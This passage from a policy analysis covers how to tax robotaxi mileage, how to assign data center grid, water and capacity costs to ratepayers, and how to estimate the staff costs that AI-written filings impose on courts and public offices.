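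A mileage tax can also work against a city's other rules. The District's bill required companies to spread their cars fairly across its eight wards, which takes empty driving, and then taxed that driving. The Innovation Majority points out that a cap on fleet size also adds empty driving, because fewer cars have to travel farther to reach each passenger. In California, empty miles per trip fell as Waymo's fleet grew, which is consistent with this. A city could exempt trips to underserved neighborhoods, but it would have to check that companies weren't using the exemption for ordinary repositioning.

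Varying the rate by hour and zone discourages driving at the busiest times and places. Chicago's charge varied by both, but crudely, with one rate from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. New York's per-trip charges are the same at 3 a.m. as at 5 p.m. If a zone charge is collected only once per trip, a car already inside the zone can circle there at no extra charge.

Robotaxis make a more precise charge practical because the companies already record where each car goes. A city could charge a few cents a mile everywhere to replace fuel tax, add a much higher rate downtown on weekdays, and charge the most for miles driven empty to reposition cars. In California, a tax on those miles alone would have to be about 48 cents a mile to raise as much as 15 cents on every mile. The District's bill would have required companies to report passenger miles, pickup miles and other miles separately each quarter. That is enough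 detail to charge a higher rate for empty miles, but not to vary the rate by street or hour.

The first rate will be partly a guess, whatever the structure. Sierra Club's *DC Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Needs Stronger Protections for Transit* (2026) asked the District to review the rate periodically and perhaps raise it as traffic changed. A city should also be able to lower the rate after a review if the cars turn out to replace Uber trips and add little traffic.

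### Taxing robotaxis and not private cars

The most serious objection to a robotaxi tax is that it favors private cars. On the five-mile trip above, a robotaxi would owe $2.07 and a private gasoline car $0.07. The private car drives 5 miles and the robotaxi 7.8, so at the same hour and on the same streets, the private car causes about 64 percent as much traffic. It would pay only 3 percent as much tax. A private driver may also pay to park or circle for a space, which narrows the gap in only some neighborhoods.

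The comparison with Uber is also a problem for the District's proposal. The San Francisco study measured congestion from human-driven ride-hail cars, and the available estimates of their empty miles are similar to those for Waymo's cars. This supports the Institute for Progress's request for an equal tax on both. The institute also wants the District to develop congestion pricing for all traffic.

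The case for starting with robotaxis is political. *Regulating Robotaxis* notes that about 92 percent of American households have a vehicle, so a mileage tax on everyone would meet enormous resistance, while robotaxi fleets do not yet have the same political support. It also warns that this opportunity may close as robotaxis become popular. Cities therefore have a good reason to set up measuring and billing early, but only a weak reason to charge a high rate on robotaxis alone, which could send riders back to human drivers. A city could begin with a low rate on all ride-hail miles and raise it when it starts charging other traffic.

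### Earmarking the money

The District's original bill reserved half of the money for public transit and half for retraining ride-hail drivers. The revised bill kept the half for transit. For the first three years, it would have split the other half between retraining and improving transportation for people with disabilities. After that, all of that half would have gone to accessibility.

These shares would provide little money. The revised bill capped the citywide fleet at 800 cars. If each drove as far as Waymo's California cars, a 7.5-cent tax would raise about $2.8 million a year. Transit would get $1.4 million of that before program costs, while the region's transit agency spends more than $2 billion a year. The Sierra Club complained that the original bill had no clear plan for putting the revenue into transit service. That bill reserved half the money for transit, but it didn't specify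 how to spend it or prevent the District from cutting its other transit funding by the same amount.

Drivers would have received about $700,000 a year for retraining, or $700 each if divided among 1,000 people. *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* (Pickar, 2026) reported that a committee of Portland's city council also discussed per-mile and driver-retraining fees in July 2026. Councilor Mitch Green said fees meant to deal with lost jobs were "going to be large". A simple calculation supports his statement, since giving 1,000 drivers $10,000 each in one year would require charging a fleet of 800 vehicles about 27 cents a mile.

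A rate chosen to meet that target would have no connection to congestion. It would also provide the least money when robotaxis were few and the most after they had replaced many drivers, unless the city borrowed against later revenue. The Institute for Progress would rather give displaced drivers cash than training, because most drive part-time and their needs vary. It would limit the payments to people who already relied on ride-hailing for most of their income. Cash is probably a better use of a small fund, since a retraining program has to pay for administration and teachers before any driver benefits.

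Earmarking a tax can help it pass by showing voters what they will get, but the recipients come to depend on the revenue. If a charge on empty miles works, companies drive fewer of them and revenue falls. A transit agency that had budgeted for the money would have a reason to oppose a higher rate on empty miles and prefer a tax on passenger trips, which brings in steadier revenue but does less to reduce traffic. The District could avoid this by funding transit from general revenue and using the mileage tax for one-time projects, such as bus lanes or loading zones where robotaxis can stop without blocking traffic.

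## Charging data centers for power, water and local services

A large new data center can raise electricity costs for everyone else on the grid. A 100-megawatt (MW) data center running steadily uses about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes. Other customers often share the cost of the substations and lines it needs, as in Virginia. The extra demand can also raise the price of power plant capacity for every buyer, including households that use no more than before. If the data center never opens, or uses much less power than it reserved, the utility still recovers the cost of the equipment from the customers who remain connected.

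### Dividing the cost of a shared grid

Utility regulators generally follow the principle of cost causation, which means that customers should pay the costs they cause. A cost-of-service study sorts a utility's spending into generation, transmission and local distribution, then divides each part among classes of customers, such as households and factories. The cost of a substation that serves one data center is easy to assign, but the cost of a regional transmission line is harder to divide because each class's share depends on how the study measures use.

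Suppose a power line costs $30 million a year and serves a data center that draws a steady 100 MW and a town that averages 100 MW but reaches 200 MW on the hottest afternoon. If regulators divide the cost by use at the peak hour, the data center pays a third, or $10 million. If they divide it by average use, the data center pays half, or $15 million. Both methods are defensible, since engineers size the line for the hottest afternoon but customers use it all year.

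Dominion uses an "average and excess" method to divide the cost of its power plants and other equipment among customer classes. It assigns part of the cost by each class's average use and the rest by how far the class's peak exceeds its average. A data center that runs steadily has almost no excess, so it pays little of the second part.

The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) reports that, under this method, the customers moving to a new class for very large users, mostly data centers, provided a return of 6.28 percent in 2024 on the investment assigned to them. The other large businesses in their old class provided 20.75 percent. For transmission alone, the returns were 3.01 and 22.41 percent. Data centers therefore covered their assigned operating costs but contributed much less than other large businesses toward the equipment that served them.

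The commission told Dominion to develop three alternative methods for its next rate review, in 2027. In *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025), the advocacy group Clean Virginia accused the regulators of delay. The commission's July 2026 order dealt with the easier part of the problem, the substations and lines that connect customers to the grid. Most of the cost comes from shared lines and power plants.

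Virginia's legislative audit agency, JLARC, had been more favorable to the existing rates in December 2024, concluding that they assigned costs to the customers responsible for them. But even when a class of customers pays its proper share, its growth can raise costs for everyone. JLARC projected that growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation.

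### Capacity prices in PJM

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions in which power plant owners offer to be available in a future year, and the highest accepted offer generally sets the price for all accepted offers. More demand therefore raises the price of capacity that PJM would have bought anyway. The price was $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024, and it has been about ten times as high since.

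| Year beginning in June | Capacity price per MW-day | Data center demand in PJM's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | 7,927 MW |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 11,993 MW |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 17,071 MW |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 21,470 MW |

The demand figures come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuse and bad design. It estimates the effect of data centers by calculating what each auction would have cost without them in the forecast. It attributes to data centers $6.3 billion (38 percent) of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction, and $29.4 billion (46 percent) of the charges over four auctions.

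This is the best available estimate, but it measures how much less the auctions would have cost without data centers, not data centers' share of the blame. When supply is tight, removing any large group of customers lowers the price sharply. The same calculation for air conditioners might also produce a very large figure, and the two could add up to more than the total.

Limits on supply also affect capacity costs. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey, says that obstacles outside the market are preventing new plants from keeping up with demand. PJM's *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* blames both a surge in data center demand and "global supply chain friction". Only 525 MW of new or upgraded generation won a place in the July 2026 auction, Power Magazine reported, even though the price was at its legal maximum. Monitoring Analytics itself says that data centers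 did not cause all of the increase in capacity costs.

The $6.3 billion also includes what data centers will pay for their own capacity. At $325 per megawatt-day, 21,470 MW costs about $2.5 billion a year, which leaves roughly $3.8 billion for everyone else to pay. Much of that is a transfer from customers to the owners of existing plants.

About $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction was for data centers that had not been built yet, according to Utility Dive. Households will start paying for that capacity in June 2027, even if some of them never open.

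Monitoring Analytics estimates that data centers' effect on capacity prices added $11.11 to the $114.50 cost of a megawatt-hour of wholesale power in the first half of 2026. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $11 more a month if its supplier passed on that average. But the wholesale cost had risen by $38.34 in a year, and 61 percent of the increase came from the price of energy, which was highest in January. The $11.11 estimate does not include any effect data centers had on energy prices.

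Utility Dive reported that an earlier auction would have cost $3.2 billion more without a price cap. In July 2026 the cap held the price at $325, but PJM bought 6,831 MW less than its reliability standard requires (PJM, 2026). Customers therefore also face a higher risk of blackouts, which the monitor's dollar figures don't include.

The monitor wants to take new data centers out of the regular auction. Under its June proposal (Monitoring Analytics, 2026), a data center that was not online by June 1, 2026, would have to bring its own new generation or buy capacity in a separate auction. Otherwise PJM could cut its power when supplies ran short. An earlier version (Monitoring Analytics, 2026) applied to data centers of 5 MW or more and offered 15-year contracts for new plants only. Separate treatment would charge costs to the customers who cause them much more closely than a single price for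 everyone does. It would not undo the effect of data centers already running, and 15-year contracts would not speed up turbine deliveries.

### When a large customer lowers rates

A new customer can also reduce other people's bills by sharing existing costs. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year and serves 1,000 MW of demand, or $100,000 per megawatt. If a 100 MW data center joins and needs no new equipment, the cost falls to about $91,000 per megawatt. If serving it takes another $15 million a year, the cost rises to about $104,500. In this example, other customers save money if the new equipment costs less than $10 million a year.

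Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew fastest between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller increases in retail prices, or decreases after inflation. A study that Amazon commissioned from the consulting firm E3 estimated that a typical 100 MW Amazon data center paid its utility about $3.4 million a year more than it cost to serve. The study's results apply only to the utilities examined, but a data center that pays more than it costs to serve can help hold down other customers' rates.

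The state comparison is harder to dismiss, although it covers years when many grids had spare capacity. PJM now has too few power plants, so the next data center there is more likely to resemble the $15 million case. A regulator can find out which case applies by comparing the payments a customer guarantees with the cost of the equipment and capacity that customer needs. The comparison can't rely on forecasts of future use, because the customer may leave.

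### Two large-load tariffs

A large-load tariff sets electricity terms only for very large customers. Its main purpose is to keep them paying for equipment that a utility built at their request. AEP Ohio, which delivers power to Columbus and much of the rest of the state, has had one since July 2025. Dominion's tariff begins in January 2027.

| Term | AEP Ohio | Dominion |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Data centers above 25 MW | Any customer of at least 25 MW whose average use is at least 75% of its peak |
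| Minimum billed demand | Up to 85% of reserved capacity for delivery | 85% for delivery, 60% for generation |
| Contract | Up to 4 years of growth, then 8 years | 14 years, including up to 4 years of growth |
| Exit fee | 3 years of minimum charges, available only 5 years after the growth period | All minimum charges left in the contract |
| Collateral | 50% of all minimum charges in the contract | $1.5 million per MW |
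| Relief for strong credit | No collateral for companies with high credit ratings and ample cash | Up to 70% off |

AEP Ohio's tariff covers only delivery, because Ohio customers can buy power from competing suppliers. Under interim terms that regulators approved in August 2026, a data center that wants AEP Ohio's default power supply has to give 180 days' notice and pay for power bought separately for it. This prevents a data center that joins suddenly from raising the price for households on the default supply. Dominion owns power plants as well as lines, so its tariff has a minimum charge for both generation and delivery.

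The utilities also protect themselves before service begins. According to AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, an applicant for 100 MW or more pays $100,000 for a study, and a company that cancels its project or delays it by more than a year must reimburse the full cost of construction.

### A 100 MW customer that uses half

Suppose a new data center reserves 100 MW from AEP Ohio at transmission voltage but never uses more than 50 MW. The current tariff book, AEP Ohio (2026), sets a transmission charge of $6.74 per kilowatt a month, plus fixed customer charges of $26,800 a month. The table excludes the cost of the power itself and a few small charges.

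| Case | Billed demand | Monthly bill | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all 100 MW | 100 MW | $700,800 | $8.41 million |
| Uses 50 MW, with no minimum | 50 MW | $363,800 | $4.37 million |
| Uses 50 MW, under the tariff | 82.5 MW | $582,850 | $6.99 million |

The minimum for a 100 MW data center is 82.5 MW, not 85 MW, because the formula sets a lower percentage for smaller customers. The full 85 percent applies only when a company's new data centers in AEP Ohio's territory total more than about 117 MW. Data centers that had already signed contracts when the tariff took effect have a 60 percent minimum.

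The tariff collects $2.6 million a year more than a charge for actual use would. It collects $1.4 million less than it would if the customer had used all the capacity it reserved, and other customers may have to make up that difference. The utility's actual loss depends on what it built and whether someone else can use the spare capacity.

Over a 12-year contract with four years of growth, the minimum charges come to about $77 million at today's rates. A company without strong credit would have to post half of that, about $38 million, as collateral when it signed. AEP Ohio reduces the collateral by one year's minimum charges for each year of service paid on time.

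To leave early, the customer would pay an exit fee of about $21 million, equal to three years of minimum charges. It can't leave until the end of year nine, when three years remain in the contract, so leaving early saves nothing on those charges.

With Dominion, the same customer would pay for 85 MW of transmission, 85 MW of distribution if it used that service, and 60 MW of generation. If generation cost $10 per kilowatt a month, 100 MW would cost $12 million a year and the customer would pay $7.2 million. The $4.8 million gap is larger than the one in Ohio because power plants are expensive and the minimum for them is lower. Dominion could close some of the gap by selling the unused power or serving another customer.

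The collateral would be $150 million, or $45 million with the largest credit discount. Dominion releases a fourteenth of it each year. The customer could also cut its reservation by 20 percent at no cost after three years' notice, and by a further 30 percent if another customer took over that capacity. Using both options would reduce its reservation to the 50 MW it needed.

These tariffs deal well with the risk of abandoned equipment, but neither makes a data center pay for its effect on other people's capacity prices. Dominion's minimum generation charge excludes the cost of capacity from PJM's auctions. Only PJM's own rules, or enough new generation, can solve this problem, which was estimated above at $3.8 billion a year.

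### Objections to minimum payments

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the Ohio settlement and offered an alternative. According to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), the alternative would have moved more of the cost to households. The Counsel, a state office that represents residential customers, had signed the settlement, so it is not neutral.

*Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more basic objection to high charges for data centers. It invokes Ramsey pricing, an economic rule that fixed costs should fall most heavily on the customers least likely to change their behavior when prices rise. Households seldom move over a small rate increase, while a data center developer can build in Indiana or Virginia instead. If high charges drive data centers away, the remaining customers have to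 cover the fixed costs alone.

That reasoning works for existing equipment with spare capacity, but not for a substation or line that the utility would build only for the data center. If the data center won't pay for that equipment and goes elsewhere, no one else is harmed, because the utility doesn't have to build it. Ramsey pricing also ignores fairness, since it charges households more on the grounds that they can't leave.

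Data centers' requests for power from AEP Ohio fell from about 30,000 MW before the tariff to about 13,000 MW afterward. Developers often ask several utilities for power for one project, and a request that a developer drops when it has to put up money was probably a poor reason to build a transmission line. Some of the drop may still be lost investment, but nobody can tell how many projects Ohio lost without knowing where they went.

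### Pledges to pay the full cost

Technology companies made several promises about these costs in 2026. In January, Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, and that it would not seek local property tax breaks. In February, Anthropic said it would pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers needed. In March, seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge. They promised to build, bring or buy the generation they needed and to pay for new grid equipment whether or not they used the power.

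These promises don't bind a company until it signs a service contract with a minimum payment or a regulator puts the same terms in a tariff. The White House pledge is voluntary, and a household whose bill goes up can't sue to enforce it. State regulators set most retail rates, and federal regulators have to approve PJM's market rules.

Officials can test a pledge against the 100 MW example. A company that has promised to pay the full cost of its equipment should agree to cover any part of the $1.4 million a year that the utility can't recover elsewhere, even though AEP Ohio's tariff doesn't require it. The effect on capacity prices is a harder test, because a company that pays the auction price for its own power doesn't compensate its neighbors for a higher price on theirs. Anthropic said it would work to estimate and cover such price effects where new generation wasn't yet running, which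 goes further than a promise to pay for wires, but it set no formula.

### Water, roads and fire protection

Local governments can charge a developer for its share of new public facilities through an impact fee, a one-time charge on construction. Governments usually make the fee a condition of a building permit, so the fee has to satisfy the constitutional test in the Sheetz case. A county therefore needs a separate calculation for each kind of facility.

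A data center's water connection fee can depend heavily on whether it is based on average or peak use. JLARC found that most Virginia data centers used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. Many that cool by evaporation need the most water on hot days, when residents are also watering their lawns. Suppose a data center averages 400,000 gallons a day but needs 1 million on the hottest day. If a home uses 300 gallons a day and pays an assumed $5,000 to connect, charging the data center at the same rate would produce a fee of about $6.7 million based on its average use, or about $16.7 million based on its peak.

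The second figure overstates the proper fee if homes also use more water on hot days, so the utility should compare the data center's peak use with homes' peak use. It should also ask whether the data center can use recycled water or switch to another cooling method when supplies are tight. Cooling without evaporation usually takes more electricity, so a data center with a low water fee can put more demand on the grid.

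Data centers bring heavy trucks during construction and relatively few cars afterward. A standard road fee based on office traffic would charge for too many commuters and leave out the damage from the trucks. The county would do better to inspect the truck routes before and after construction and bill the developer for repairs. Fire departments may also need training and equipment for large battery rooms and diesel tanks. An impact fee can help buy a fire engine, but it usually can't pay for the crew. Property taxes have to cover that cost, which would be about $5 million a year at the San Francisco pay rates used earlier.

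A community agreement can go further, because the developer accepts it by contract. The developer might agree to pay for a park, limit noise or cap its water use. The agreement is worth little unless it states who pays, when, and what happens if the company sells the site. A county should also keep payments for community benefits, such as parks, separate from payments for the public costs the data center causes, because a large gift to a school could otherwise hide an unpaid bill for a water main.

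### Tax exemptions and property taxes

A data center can pay its county far more in taxes than the county spends on services for it. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, has estimated that it receives about $26 in taxes from them for every dollar it spends on services for them. JLARC found that data centers provided up to 31 percent of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with established data center industries. Virginia localities tax the expensive computers in data centers, and the centers bring few children to local schools.

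At the state level, Virginia exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax on their equipment, an exemption JLARC valued at $928 million in fiscal year 2023. Subtracting the full amount from the industry's tax payments would overstate the revenue Virginia lost, because some data centers would have gone elsewhere without the exemption and paid the state nothing.

The result depends almost entirely on that baseline. In 2019 JLARC estimated that 90 percent of the investment would not have come to Virginia without the exemption. On that assumption, governments lost only about $93 million in revenue. A Georgia state audit estimated that about 70 percent of the investment there would have come without that state's exemption. Applying Georgia's share to Virginia gives a loss of about $650 million. Companies also come to Virginia for its fiber networks and existing data centers, so an analyst should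 report results across this range.

Even a large net tax gain from data centers does not remove the reason to charge them for grid costs. Loudoun County keeps the property tax it collects from them, while households elsewhere in Virginia and in other PJM states pay higher capacity prices. If lawmakers want the tax gains to offset electricity bills, they have to transfer the money to those households.

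### How much of the load is AI

These figures cover everything data centers do, including storing photographs, streaming video and processing payments as well as running AI. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023. Servers with the specialized chips that AI relies on used more than 40 terawatt-hours, or about 23 percent, excluding cooling. This only approximates AI's share, because some of those chips do other work and some AI runs on ordinary servers.

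AI accounts for a larger share of the growth in data center electricity use than of current use, and growth requires new equipment. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that AI-type servers would account for almost half of the worldwide increase by 2030, and ordinary servers for about a fifth. Dividing the electricity for cooling and other equipment in the same proportion brings AI's share of the increase to about 70 percent.

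If these shares hold for the $6.3 billion from PJM's July 2026 auction, AI's part is between $1.4 billion and $4.4 billion. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because new data centers account for most of the recent pressure on capacity. But the shares come from national and worldwide data, and PJM doesn't record what its customers' computers are doing.

An electricity charge should not depend on whether the computers run AI. A megawatt for video streaming needs the same substation as a megawatt for a chatbot, and a company could move work between buildings to avoid an AI surcharge. Dominion's tariff is better on this point than AEP Ohio's because it applies to any customer with the same size and pattern of use, including a factory. Some AI training causes rapid swings in power use. If these swings require extra equipment, a utility can measure them at the meter and charge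 for them.

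## Measuring what general-purpose AI costs courts, police and public offices

The costs that chatbots create for public offices are harder to measure than those of robotaxis. A stalled car has a license plate and belongs to a known company, but a complaint drafted with a chatbot looks like any other. People seldom say that they used AI, the text could have come from dozens of tools, and the sender may have rewritten much of it. Some of the extra work comes from people with good claims who could never afford a lawyer. An office can still estimate what AI costs it over a year, but it can rarely do so for a single document.

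### Court filings

The best evidence comes from US federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted 41,490 civil cases involving people without lawyers in fiscal year 2025, up from an average of 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022. The figures exclude prisoners' cases. The share of cases with a self-represented party stayed near 11 percent for two decades, then rose to 16.8 percent. These cases also produced more work, averaging 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in their first 180 days by spring 2025, compared with 16.9 before.

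Those counts are reliable, but AI's role in them is inferred. Everyone gained access to chatbots at once, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown causation. They ran a commercial AI detector, Pangram, on 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, and the flagged share then rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 18 percent in early 2026. Georgetown Law describes this sample as self-represented filings, but it also included lawyers' complaints and probably overrepresented them.

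Georgetown Law offers two other explanations for the growth: household debt and the retreat of federal enforcement agencies in 2025. Debt is the weaker explanation, because people who fall behind on payments get sued, and almost all the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. Cohen-Sasson (2026) also found in *The New Pro Se* that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent, when a surge of people in financial trouble would probably have raised it. The retreat of enforcement could explain part of the jump in 2025, but the self-represented share had already reached 14.5 percent in 2024. AI probably caused much of the growth, though nobody has shown how much.

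Cohen-Sasson scored 12,842 self-represented complaints on three signs of chatbot prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. After ChatGPT's release, the share with high scores rose by 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints but by only 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's style. The high-scoring complaints cited more law, but among finished cases, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. People who had not appeared in the sample before filed 79.4 percent of the high-scoring complaints, so serial filers don't explain the pattern.

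State courts handle most American cases and have weaker data. Their civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, which suggests AI as a possible cause. AI seems unlikely to explain the 2023 rise, since Pangram flagged only 1 percent of the federal complaints from that year. The evidence is better for later years. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined in Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. The study left out debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Among complaints from people without lawyers, the share rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford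 Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI.

The Stanford team also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers chose its settings using nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found invented citations, a strong sign that AI wrote them. But people who submit invented citations are careless users, and filings by careful users may look different.

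Judges disagree about the burden of AI-generated filings. One called the problem "an existential threat to the federal courts", according to GigaLaw's *AI-Generated Legal Filings Creating Burdens for Court System*. Another, Judge Braswell, finds cases easier to rule on when AI has helped with the drafting, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). Shah and Levy found that cases take no longer to finish than before, but none of these sources measured how much time staff spent on them.

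### Complaints, records requests and planning objections

The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services* (2026) reports that complaints about English authorities rose 33 percent in a year. *What are people complaining about?* reports that complaints about benefits and tax rose 65 percent and those about housing 46 percent. In it, the ombudsman blames failing services and a loss of public confidence.

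Claims about AI's effect on public offices rest mostly on impressions. BriefTea's *AI Emails Are Clogging UK Councils And MP Inboxes*, a summary of a report in The Guardian, cites local government lawyers who say that complaints that once ran to two pages are often ten times longer, and an MP's caseworker who thinks AI writes about half of the emails the office receives. Transport for London received a record 4,769 information requests in a year, but that count doesn't show whether people or AI wrote them. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints* comes closer to a measurement. In a small sample of cases, up to a third of the replies to the Ombudsman's initial assessments appeared to be largely AI-written, and some took caseworkers significant time to verify.

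The widest collection of such reports covers 84 cases in 11 countries, including records requests and planning objections, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications*. In each case, a public body or a credible observer blamed AI for a surge. The collection shows that the worry is widespread, but because it includes only offices with surges, it can't show how many had none. Lawyers writing in Local Government Lawyer say only that they "suspect" a link between AI and the rise in records requests.

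Chatbots also prevent some complaints. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports that research by England's Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers, found that AI was more likely to steer people away from complaining than toward it. Officials never see the complaints people decide not to send, so their impressions don't account for this saving.

### Police, public websites and software patches

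Most evidence on hoax emergency calls comes from individual cases. In October 2025, police in the United States and Britain warned about a prank in which teenagers used image generators to make their parents believe a stranger was in the house. Some parents called the police. To count such calls, a police force would need a field for suspected AI use in its dispatch log.

Counts of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery are easy to misread. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. In the United States, the clearinghouse that passes reports to police received 485,000 reports linked to generative AI in the first half of 2025, up from 67,000 in all of 2024. But it later said that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data collected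 for training its models, and that these reports lacked the details police needed to act. Multiplying the number of reports by an hourly cost would therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the cost to police. A police unit should instead record how long investigators spend working out whether the child in an image is real.

Crawlers are programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models. They leave better records because servers log every request. In a 2025 survey by the GLAM-E Lab, a research project on cultural institutions, 39 of 43 respondents reported a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of them blamed AI crawlers. Institutions with a problem were probably more likely to answer. Two website operators have published firmer numbers. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, found that bots accounted for about 35 percent of its page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic,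 because they request obscure pages that its servers don't keep ready. Read the Docs, which hosts software manuals, paid more than $5,000 for bandwidth after one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in a month.

How much AI adds to the cost of patching software depends heavily on the baseline. The main public catalog of software flaws gained about 40,000 entries in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025, but it doesn't reliably record whether AI found them. The flaws that AI finds were also already there, and an agency that spends 100 hours installing a patch may avoid a break-in that would have taken thousands of hours to clean up. The cost due to AI is the extra work of patching more flaws in less time, including overtime and failures from rushed updates, minus the cost of the break-ins avoided. Agencies could start by logging emergency patches separately from routine ones.

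### Estimating how many filings AI wrote

An office can start by randomly sampling filings as they arrive, such as 400 over a year. Staff record the minutes they spend on each one. An analyst runs the texts through an AI detector only afterward, so that the results can't affect how staff record their time.

The detector's count needs correcting because it misses some AI-written filings and flags some human ones. The detection rate is the share of AI-written filings it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written filings it flags. Together they produce the flagged share:

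flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If the detector flags 20 percent of filings, catches 90 percent of AI text and wrongly flags 5 percent of human text, the true share is 15 ÷ 85, or about 17.6 percent. The same 20 percent can mean very different things with other error rates:

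| Flagged share | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 17.6% |
| 20% | 90% | 15% | 6.7% |
| 20% | 50% | 5% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 32% | 5% | 55.6% |

An office can easily measure the false-positive rate by running the detector on filings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The detection rate is harder to measure. *SnapJudge* (2026) tested a newer version of Pangram on AI-written mathematical proofs, and the detector caught only 32 percent of them when given text extracted from PDFs. Legal prose may give better results, but courts also work from PDFs and scans. An office should have staff write test filings with several popular chatbots, print and scan them like real ones, and repeat the test every year as the chatbots change.

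Published figures need the same correction. Cohen-Sasson's figure of 13.9 percentage points already excludes the complaints that would have scored high before ChatGPT, so it corresponds to the formula's numerator. If the method detected half of the AI-written complaints and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, the true share of AI-written complaints would be about 31 percent.

Sampling adds more uncertainty. With 400 filings, a flagged share of 20 percent has a margin of error of about 4 points, which puts the true share in the first example between 13 and 22 percent. The formula also assumes that the detector has the same error rates for everyone. Georgetown Law cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers, so an office that serves many immigrants should measure false positives on its own old filings.

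### Turning the share into a staff cost

The share of filings made with AI isn't enough to work out the cost, because many people who used a chatbot would have filed anyway. To estimate how much work AI added, an office needs to compare its workload with that of places or periods with less AI use.

The federal data allow a rough comparison. In case types where people often sue without a lawyer, such as civil rights, docket entries per self-represented case rose from 16.4 to 24.3. In complex types, such as patents, they rose only from 19.0 to 19.2. Subtracting the second increase from the first leaves 7.7 additional entries per case. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups equally, such as a new filing system, but not that of a real increase in civil rights disputes.

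Suppose a tribunal received 9,000 filings in the year before chatbots became common and 10,000 last year. Over the same period, filings grew by 5 percent at similar tribunals that accept only a short standard form. At that rate this tribunal would have received 9,450, so 550 of its filings are extra. The corrected detector count implies that people wrote 1,765 filings with AI, and the example assumes that these include all 550 extra filings. Staff spent an average of 50 minutes on a filing written with AI and 35 on any other. The example also assumes that an hour of staff time costs $100, including benefits and overhead.

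| AI-written filings | Number | Extra minutes each | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra filings | 550 | 50 | 458 | $45,800 |
| Filings that would have come anyway | 1,215 | 15 | 304 | $30,400 |
| Total | 1,765 | | 762 | $76,200 |

Charging the full 50 minutes for every AI-written filing would give $147,100, nearly twice as much. The estimate depends more on the comparison with similar tribunals than on the AI detector. If filings at those tribunals had grown by 11 percent, only about 10 filings would count as extra and the cost would fall to $44,700, while the sampling error in the AI share moves the total only between about $65,000 and $88,000.

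The net cost could be only about $2,700 if AI made filings clearer, as Judge Braswell finds, and staff needed only 25 minutes for each. The time saved on the 1,215 filings would then nearly cancel the time spent on the 550.

Offices can save staff time by using AI themselves. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that law students with an AI assistant were 25.9 percent faster and 5.6 percent more accurate when reviewing debt cases. Court staff have more practice than students and might gain less.

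The $45,800 also includes time spent on valid claims. A tribunal is doing its job when it hears a valid claim from someone who could not have written it before, even though the cost is new. An analyst should therefore split the extra filings by outcome. Dismissal is an imperfect test of whether a claim was valid, because courts also dismiss valid claims over procedural mistakes.

### User, provider or developer

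The person who sends an AI-written filing, the company that offers the tool, or the model's developer could pay for it. The user chooses to file and can check whether a cited case exists. But a user without legal training may not know that chatbots invent cases, and often has the least money of the three.

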